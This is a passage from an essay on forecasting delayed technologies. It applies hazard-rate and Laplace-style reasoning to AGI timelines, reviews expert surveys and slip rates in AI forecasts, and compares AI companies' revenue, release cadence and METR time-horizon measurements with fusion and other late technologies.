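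Hall also found his pattern after he knew which forecasts had failed, and he was arguing for a position on energy. Albright's explanation, that costs kept falling in some fields, accounts for the successful forecasts in computing at least as well as Hall's pattern does.

### When "always twenty years away" is a sound forecast

The 1960s lists show how often experts were wrong about dates, but a date that keeps moving doesn't always mean that somebody made a mistake. Suppose a technology has a 1-in-20 chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. This yearly chance is the hazard rate, and if it is constant, the expected wait is:

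expected wait = 1 ÷ hazard rate = 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years

If a technology has the same 5% chance of arriving every year, the expected wait is always 20 years. Each year it doesn't arrive, the forecast date moves back by a year, which is a slip rate of 1, even though every forecast was correct. Radioactive atoms behave the same way, since an atom that has lasted a century is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one.

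This defence of the joke weakens with time. At a hazard rate of 1 in 20 a year, a technology has a 64% chance of arriving within 20 years and only a 2.8% chance of taking more than 70. Someone who gave this forecast for fusion in the 1950s could reasonably have repeated it in the 1970s. By now they should suspect that the hazard rate was lower than they thought.

A constant hazard rate also implies that earlier work does not bring success any closer. That may be reasonable for a field waiting for an idea that somebody could have at any time, but it describes fusion poorly, because the best tokamaks improved almost 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995.

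### When nobody knows the odds

In practice nobody knows the hazard rate, and the wait so far is part of the evidence about it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with a similar problem by asking how confident someone should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated every possible rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. Applied to a technology that has failed to arrive in each of n years, his rule gives:

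chance of arrival next year = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

chance of arrival within k years = k ÷ (n + 1 + k)

After 70 years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. The chance within 20 years is 20 ÷ 91, or 22%, and it reaches 50% at 71 years.

Under this rule, the median wait is always one year more than the time already spent. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalled a similar pattern in fusion research, where "the only time scale is the elapsed time." The rule also produces the same slip rate of 2, because each year of failure makes the remaining wait a year longer and so moves the expected date two years later.

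Turchi thought a late technology could avoid this pattern. He believed electric rocket propulsion had done so, partly because engineers could test new versions often and measure progress by more than the passing of time. He feared that fusion machines were too big and expensive to test that often, but hoped some start-ups could make them smaller and cheaper. His letter lists one such start-up as his affiliation.

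### Counting effort instead of years

Laplace's rule counts attempts, and an attempt doesn't have to be a year. Someone could treat each million dollars spent, or each year of one researcher's work, as having the same unknown chance of success. After a large number of failed attempts, the rule gives an even chance of success by the time the total number of attempts has doubled. If total effort to date grows by a fraction g each year, the median wait is therefore:

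median wait = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

If total effort grows 20% a year, it doubles in 3.8 years, so the median wait is also 3.8 years. The table applies the rule to the same history of failure, measured in different ways.

| What counts as an attempt | Chance next year | Chance within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year, after 70 failures | 1.4% | 22% | 71 years |
| A unit of effort, with the total growing 3.5% a year | 3.4% | 50% | 20 years |
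| A unit of effort, with the total growing 20% a year | 17% | 97% | 3.8 years |

The middle row shows another way the joke could come true. As long as total effort grows 3.5% a year, it always takes 20 years to double, so the technology is always 20 years away. If spending stops, the total stops growing and the technology never arrives, much as under the lowest budget in the 1976 fusion plan.

The same record of failure can support very different forecasts, depending on whether one counts years or effort. The 97% in the last row is not good evidence that a fast-growing field is about to succeed, because it assumes that total effort will grow 38-fold over the next 20 years and that the last dollar will be as useful as the first.

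The RAND experts also thought that arrival dates depended on effort. The weapons panel gave separate dates for normal development and for a crash programme, and for more than half of the weapons it expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. When panellists also had to predict whether there would be a crash programme, the spread of their dates typically grew by about 40%.

### Davidson's priors for AI

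Davidson (2021) applied this reasoning to AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He started by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. The estimate deliberately leaves out everything researchers know about how close they are to AGI.

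If each year counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, and Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. By the same formula, an observer in 1956 would have given AGI a 95% chance of arriving within 20 years, which is far too high for an ambitious new field. He replaced the 50% with a smaller starting chance of 1 in X. In the version he prefers, the formula becomes:

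chance of arrival within k years = k ÷ (n + X − 1 + k)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. To choose X, Davidson considered reference classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and settled on a range from 100 to 1,000. If X is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. The chance is 9% if X is 100 and about 1% if X is 1,000.

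His central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he measured effort by researchers' time instead, and to 15% when he measured it by the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. These estimates are much lower than the 97% in the table, partly because he counts attempts by percentage increases in the total, so going from 100 researcher-years to 200 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. He combined the three measures, started with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs that he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%.

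In this framework, the long wait for AGI is only weak evidence that it is still far off. If the chance of success in the first year of research was 1 in 300, the chance of AGI within the next 16 years was 5.1% in 1956 and 4.2% in 2020, after 64 years of failure. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

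The same arithmetic shows when a long delay suggests that a technology will never arrive. Suppose somebody starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a technology is impossible. If they expect a possible technology to have a steady 1-in-20 chance of arriving each year, 70 years of failure should raise that 10% to 80%. If they use Davidson's starting chance of 1 in 300 instead, the same 70 years should raise it only to 12%. A long delay therefore counts heavily against forecasters who promised quick success, but much less against the technology itself, because the forecasters may have set the odds too high.

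A comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, calls the result "useless" and objects that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give one a probability. Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might require, and says a different mathematical form would give similar answers. This is a good answer to the complaint about trials, but he agrees that the starting probability is hard to pin down, and it affects the result more than anything else in the model.

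A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's introduction to the work, pointed out that the same method should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and an end to ageing. The reader is right, and the result isn't absurd. If ten such goals each had an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, we would expect about one to arrive by then, and some might have lower odds because fewer people are working on them.

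Another comment on that post argued for earlier dates. If the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially until it does, half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival, so a typical one should expect it soon. This is the effort clock applied to people instead of work. The argument assumes that interest keeps growing until the technology succeeds. Fusion researchers in the 1970s could have made the same argument while their funding was surging, but that funding later fell.

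### Who chooses the reference class?

In October 2005, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this kind of forecast on a mailing list. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who later reviewed Davidson's report, and Yudkowsky studied the risks of advanced AI. They discussed the "outside view", which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases rather than starting from the details of the case itself (the "inside view").

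Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that AI has no outside view because no past situation is similar enough. He held that an outside view requires looking up what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing." Hanson had suggested looking at predictions of events that the forecaster called unprecedented, and counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who thinks of such a class already has a good idea of what the count will show. He asked why Hanson hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He also objected that nobody keeps a list of these predictions, so the researcher would have to decide which ones count and would remember the ones that fit.

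In a reply with the same title, Hanson (2005) argued that people can analyse any set of cases statistically, and that a biased choice of cases is a reason to be careful rather than to give up. He said the inside view is wrong so often that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. He also quoted research which found that people treat important decisions as unique even when they could look up similar ones.

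Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted that the outside view works for students' homework. Students who expected to finish ten days before a deadline finished one day before it, as they had the previous time, so their record was a better guide than their plans. With AI, he thought, people play "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it:

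- One blogger put the technological singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true.
- Hanson put it with the rise of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each had brought much faster growth, and he inferred that the next change could make the world economy double every week or two.
- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and the start of human design, and would expect an even bigger break with the past.

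He preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thought the two views differed only in degree, and that what mattered was how reliable the concepts behind each had proved in the past.

Yudkowsky is right that none of these three classes can decide the question, since each person chose one that led to the conclusion he already favoured. But his alternative, the inside view, has a poor record too. The RAND panels and Kahn and Wiener had many detailed reasons for their forecasts, yet Kahn and Wiener's came true about half as often as they expected. This supports Hanson's distrust of the inside view.

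The lists from the 1960s avoid part of the problem, because their compilers chose the items before anyone knew the outcomes. But someone still has to decide whether to judge AI by all 100 of Kahn and Wiener's innovations, 45% of which arrived on time, or only by those in computing and communication, 80% of which did. By Yudkowsky's own standard, the best comparison would be with earlier predictions of human-level AI.

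## Forecast dates for human-level AI since the 1950s

Machine translation is one goal that AI researchers achieved decades later than first predicted. On 7 January 1954, in New York, an IBM computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Researchers at Georgetown University and IBM had picked the sentences to suit a program with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machine translation might well be achieved in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

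Ten years later, the American agencies that paid for this research set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to judge its progress. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and most of the American funding soon ended.

Machine translation's early successes were narrow. From 1977 Canada used it for weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary. It became useful for ordinary text after researchers stopped writing grammar rules by hand and built programs that learned from huge numbers of human translations. Google launched a free service using this approach in 2006. In 2016 it began moving the service to neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, and reported that they cut errors by about 60% on average. People now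 translate menus, messages and web pages on their phones, though they still hire human translators for contracts and novels.

If machine translation arrived in 2016, Dostert's later date of 1959 slipped 57 years in 62, a slip rate of 0.92. Taking 2006 as the arrival date gives 0.90. Someone who called machine translation a receding technology in 1990 would have been right about its record but wrong to infer that it would never work. ALPAC's report may have delayed the field somewhat, but more money would probably not have been enough in 1966, because the method that finally worked needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had then.

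### The first dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins its history of AI forecasts with the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 he estimated that by 2000 a computer would be able to pass for human in 30% of tests by typed conversation.

Two of the best-known forecasts of the 1960s were bolder. Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

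Simon's date was therefore 1985. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's was between 1992 and 1997. By 1997 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but no machine could do all the work of a secretary or a cleaner. Simon's forecast is easier to judge because "any work" leaves little room for argument, while Minsky could have disputed what counted as a few compartments.

The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected a small group of scientists to make a significant advance in AI in one summer. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) conclude that the workshop proposal was wildly inaccurate, but would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticized the field, turned out to be much closer to the truth than the AI researchers of the 1960s,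 who had better credentials.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke that AI is always about twenty years away against a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to one year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance of human-level AI if there was one.

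In one set of 95 predictions, the most common forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 34 of the predictions (36%). If forecasters in every decade favour a wait of about twenty years, the date recedes by a year every year, a slip rate of 1, as in the joke. But almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and forecasts made at about the same time often differed by fifty years. Some forecasters also kept to one date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil described his prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 as "consistent", which would make its slip rate 0.

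One cynical explanation for the twenty-year forecast is that it makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too far off for anyone to prove it wrong during the researcher's career. Another theory is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this theory on 55 predictions and found little support for it, since only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

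They also compared the whole collection with the 15 predictions that had already failed, and found that the predicted waits for AI looked much the same. This is only a weak reason to doubt the other predictions, because the failed group could not include forecasts whose dates had not yet passed, such as a 1970 prediction of AI in 2070.

Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument is stronger. Experts judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may never find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" (steady work and money) from "insight" (a new idea). A project manager can estimate roughly when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. Many AI forecasters assumed that AI would arrive when computers matched some property of the brain, such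 as its number of operations per second. Such a forecast works only if AI requires no new insight, which the forecasters often didn't show.

### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging claim was that experts' forecasts looked the same as non-experts'. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, traced this claim to a misread spreadsheet.

The published data had a column for "expert authority", one of several recording how forecasters had reached their dates, but no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The label seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on the opinions of experts. It applied to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts. They counted the other 33 as non-expert predictions, even when an AI researcher had made the forecast using a detailed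 model.

As a result, Rodney Brooks, Kurzweil and I. J. Good appeared in both groups. The journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert, but the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala agree this was a mistake, though their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats the original claim.

Armstrong then broke down an edited version of the data by the forecaster's occupation:

| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
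|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. That doesn't show they knew more, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", but still finds that every group except "others" preferred dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The correction therefore removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but most of the evidence for the joke remains.

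### Surveys of AI researchers

Collections of published predictions overrepresent people who enjoy making them. Surveys partly avoid this problem by asking many researchers the same questions. AI Impacts has run the largest series of these surveys since 2016, inviting people who recently published at leading AI conferences.

The surveys cover "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives probabilities for several dates, and the researchers find the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. A separate question covers the date of "full automation of labour", when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

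*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, or by 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The slip rates in the table are calculated from the dates.

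| Survey | Machines can do every task | Slip rate | Machines can do every occupation | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | 2138 | – |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | −0.2 | 2164 | 4.3 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | −11 | 2116 | −41 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | −4 | 2098 | −15 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for machines that could do every task hardly changed, while the date for every occupation became later by more than four years per year. The same series of surveys could therefore have supported or contradicted the joke, depending on which date was used. Since 2022, both dates have become much earlier.

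The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only fourteen months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Part of the change may come from who answered, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered authors from two conferences and the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues. The 2024 survey also used six, so a wider range of venues doesn't explain the further five-year fall between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

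According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent its latest survey invitation to almost 20,000 addresses, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

### Every task but not every job

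In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but not every job until 2098. This makes little sense, because jobs are made up of tasks. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a later date, since businesses take time to adopt new machines. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to consider whether the machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large.

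Perhaps researchers who think about occupations picture particular jobs, such as surgeon or nursery teacher, and notice difficulties that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Whatever the reason, at least one of the two dates is a poor guide to what the researchers would conclude if they considered both questions together. Sarma and colleagues say that even smaller changes, such as asking for the chance by a given year instead of the year in which the chance reaches 50%, can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

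The trend also depends on the starting point. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report that the experts they surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence. They defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is an easier target than doing every task better and more cheaply. Some respondents had also attended a conference on AGI. Still, in December 2024 researchers gave a date two years later than experts had given more than a decade earlier.

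### Forecasts that moved later

In at least one recent survey, the forecast date moved later. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers and recontacted some who had answered in 2016. They reported in 2022 that the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076 among the recontacted researchers. The date moved 14 years in three years, a slip rate of almost 5 years per year. Researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060.

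The shift to 2076 may partly reflect a change in the questions, since Zhang and colleagues altered the definition, according to AI Impacts. But the 2019 respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. As with tasks and occupations, the date for human-level AI didn't follow from the researchers' other expectations. If the change in the overall date was real, it came only three years before the surveys began to shift sharply toward earlier dates.

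A more recent example comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events and can update their answers. In August 2025 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in April 2027, 20 months away. By July 2026 they expected it in August 2028, 25 months away. The date had moved back 16 months in 11 months, a slip rate of about 1.5. A technology that always stays the same number of years away has a slip rate of 1.

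To meet the question's peculiar definition, however, one system has to pass a particular kind of Turing test, do well on a language test and a maths exam, and learn to play an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little reason to build a system that does all four, or to arrange the tests, so the date could slip even if systems were improving as quickly as forecasters had expected. Sarma and colleagues also say that the expected wait on Metaculus's AGI questions had already shrunk from about 50 years to about five by 2025.

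In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts when they expected AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 2047.

Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer gave this an 80% chance. The median date under that assumption was 2050, so the answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Without the assumption, the median date would be later.

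The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, appears to have moved its forecast later and then earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The words "After All" suggest that the group had previously moved its forecast later. An intelligence explosion is a different event from the arrival of human-level AI.

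### Does being right about next year help?

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042, but AI forecasters also make shorter-term predictions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. The median respondent expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030, twenty years before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AGI. People who choose to answer such a survey may be more inclined than most to expect AI soon, like the AGI researchers in Armstrong's breakdown.

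Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. The survey's good results on test scores are therefore little evidence for the date of 2030. The two groups could agree about the next year's test scores and still disagree about how much work would remain once AI did well on the tests.

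Forecasters can even disagree about whether human-level AI already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, so 66% thought it existed or would within five years. The sample was small, and the poll's definition of AGI required only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

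In the same poll, 52.4% of respondents said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, when it arrives depends on the kind of insight that Armstrong and Sotala consider especially hard to predict.

### Forecasters can be wrong together

In a review drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, Sarma and colleagues find that expected dates for human-level AI have moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They argue that the agreement between these independent methods strengthens the evidence, though all of them have serious limits.

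But the methods are not very independent. The researchers who answered the surveys, the people who bet on the dates and the people who built the models all saw ChatGPT appear, and they read one another's forecasts. If progress since then has given a misleading impression of how much work remains, it could have misled all of them. In the mid-1960s, Simon, Minsky and RAND's automation panel also broadly agreed, giving dates between 1985 and about 1997 for machines with broadly human abilities, and all were wrong. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few forecasts with known outcomes to check how reliable any of the methods is.

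The dates can at least show whether human-level AI has been receding. Between Simon's 1965 forecast and the 2016 survey, the expected date slipped from 1985 to 2061, or 76 years in 51, a slip rate of 1.5. By December 2024 it had moved 19 years earlier, to 2042, a rate of about −2.2. Over the whole period the date slipped 57 years in about 60, a rate of 0.95.

The comparison is inexact because Simon's prediction is one man's, while the survey dates are averages of many people's. The surveys also specify machines that are better and cheaper than workers, which Simon did not. Even so, the date has receded over the long run, roughly as sceptics say, but not over the past decade. Published dates for fusion also slipped for a long time, and they have since stopped receding but have not moved closer.

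A forecast date that moves earlier is not necessarily a sign of good forecasting. If researchers had been well informed in 2016, they would not have needed to move their forecast by 19 years in less than a decade. Either they were much too pessimistic then or they are too optimistic now. The forecasts alone can't show which, but AI's measured abilities can help.

The recent slip rate can't predict the arrival date either. In December 2024 the forecast wait was about 18 years. If the slip rate stayed at −4, the true wait would be 18 ÷ (1 + 4), or 3.6 years, and machines would be able to do every task by the middle of 2028. At the −2.2 measured since 2016, that would happen in about 2030. At the rate on Metaculus between 2025 and 2026, weakly general AI would never arrive. These results conflict because each assumes that forecasters will keep revising their dates at the rate used to calculate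 it.

The 18-year wait also falls in the range that forecasters have favoured since the 1950s. If researchers surveyed in December 2028 still predict an 18-year wait, the forecast date will have moved later again.

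## AI since 2012 measured against the delayed technologies

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in a yearly contest to label photographs. They had spent about a week training it on 1.2 million pictures with two video-game graphics chips. For about 15% of the test photographs, the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks were an old idea, but developers could now improve them by adding examples and computing power, and money can buy both. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT apply the same approach to text.

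Many sceptics doubt that this approach can reach human-level AI. The five delayed technologies suggest checking three simpler things first: whether anyone pays for early versions, whether those sales help fund better ones, and how soon developers can try again.

### Who pays for AI

Moulton Taylor could not find 500 buyers for his flying car, but AI companies have had no trouble selling imperfect versions of their technology. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in November that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers. That was 8.5% of its weekly users, which puts the total at nearly 1.2 billion. Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude models, said in its prospectus that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies had each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to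 put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue figures are the most reliable in the industry, because it had to file accounts with the American securities regulator before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The first four rows of the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The last row combines third-quarter revenue from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) with the loss that PYMNTS reports. The final column is calculated from these figures.

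| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $13.44 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | $7.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.76 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | $0.04 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million | $0.03 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but almost all of that was a bookkeeping charge. The charge arose because investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and those notes rose in value as the company did.

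Most figures for OpenAI come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports the company's third-quarter revenue and notes that the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. PYMNTS puts OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, or $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

Reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects a recent period over a whole year, conflict. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it close to $70 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gave $50 billion for the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's plan. The quarterly figure supports the lower number, because a company that takes in $10 billion in a quarter while growing 50% a quarter should end that quarter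 at an annualized rate of about $45 billion to $50 billion.

Anthropic is doing well compared with Concorde, whose makers never earned back its development costs. Anthropic's sales now cover nearly all its operating costs, including research, while OpenAI's don't yet. But customers are paying for today's AI, which may not be an early version of human-level AI. By contrast, the Coast Guard's expensive solar panels of the 1970s were the same product that later became cheap. Sceptics and enthusiasts disagree about whether Claude is an early version of a machine that can do most mental work or just a very useful program.

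### Seventy-five days between models

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, on 17 November. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will have needed about nine years to prepare its first full trial of SPARC, more than forty times as long.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the old one on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, beat the old Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. These are OpenAI's own results, and its comparison with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the professional test was uneven because Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered only 113.

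Some customers liked GPT-6.2 less than its scores would suggest. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that one early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it, and that people familiar with OpenAI's finances blamed the model for the company's flat sales. OpenAI can try again within months, and its customers can switch even sooner, since Google had released a well-received model in late November and Amazon released another in early December. By contrast, SPARC's investors may wait years for a replacement if it disappoints.

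### Do gigawatt data centres make AI more like fusion?

Computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense, at $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion more in the third quarter. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts over $500 billion in computing agreements with six partners over a decade, and Anthropic has to pay for much of this whether or not it uses the computers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts the total at about $900 billion, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread over 2027 to 2030, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its present annualized revenue.

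Some of this money pays for data centres that each draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Flyvbjerg found that projects this large tend to run late. But a data centre contains thousands of similar racks of chips, and the first can start work while builders install the rest. In this respect it is closer to a solar farm, though it costs more. If a model disappoints, its developers can train another on the same chips, which is easier than rebuilding a disappointing tokamak to a different design.

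The finances are more like fusion's, because AI companies still need outside money to cover the gap between their revenue and their commitments. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about six times what all private fusion companies have ever raised. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in early December, after reducing both the amount and its target valuation. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, and at that rate the $130 billion it holds would last just under three years.

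A collapse in funding would slow AI, as it slowed fusion. But AI companies would still have chips, working models and paying customers, whereas fusion researchers had only experiments.

### Withheld releases

No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases a new model, so AI has needed less permission than flying cars or robotaxis. Developers caused the main delays in 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

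Longer delays are possible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a slowdown in the development of advanced models, and on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on self-improving AI. Anthropic also warned investors that using AI to speed up its own research could make its models advance faster than its safety work. A serious accident could make governments more cautious, as one did with air taxis in China. If governments restricted AI, human-level AI would arrive later, but the delay would not be evidence that the problem was harder than people thought.

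### A week of work, half the time

The triple product of tokamaks rose for decades, but no customer got any electricity from them. The nearest equivalent measure for AI is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives models and skilled people the same tasks and records how long each task takes the people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and METR also reports the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

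In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours takes a little over four doublings, and GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5, which implies a doubling about every three months. That is close to METR's figure, although METR added longer tasks between the two measurements.

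A model that fails half the time is useful only if somebody can catch the failures cheaply. METR fits a curve to the results, and its shape shows how much shorter the tasks have to be if a user wants more reliability:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures give a b of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have succeeded 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the two points used to fit the curve, so it is only rough.

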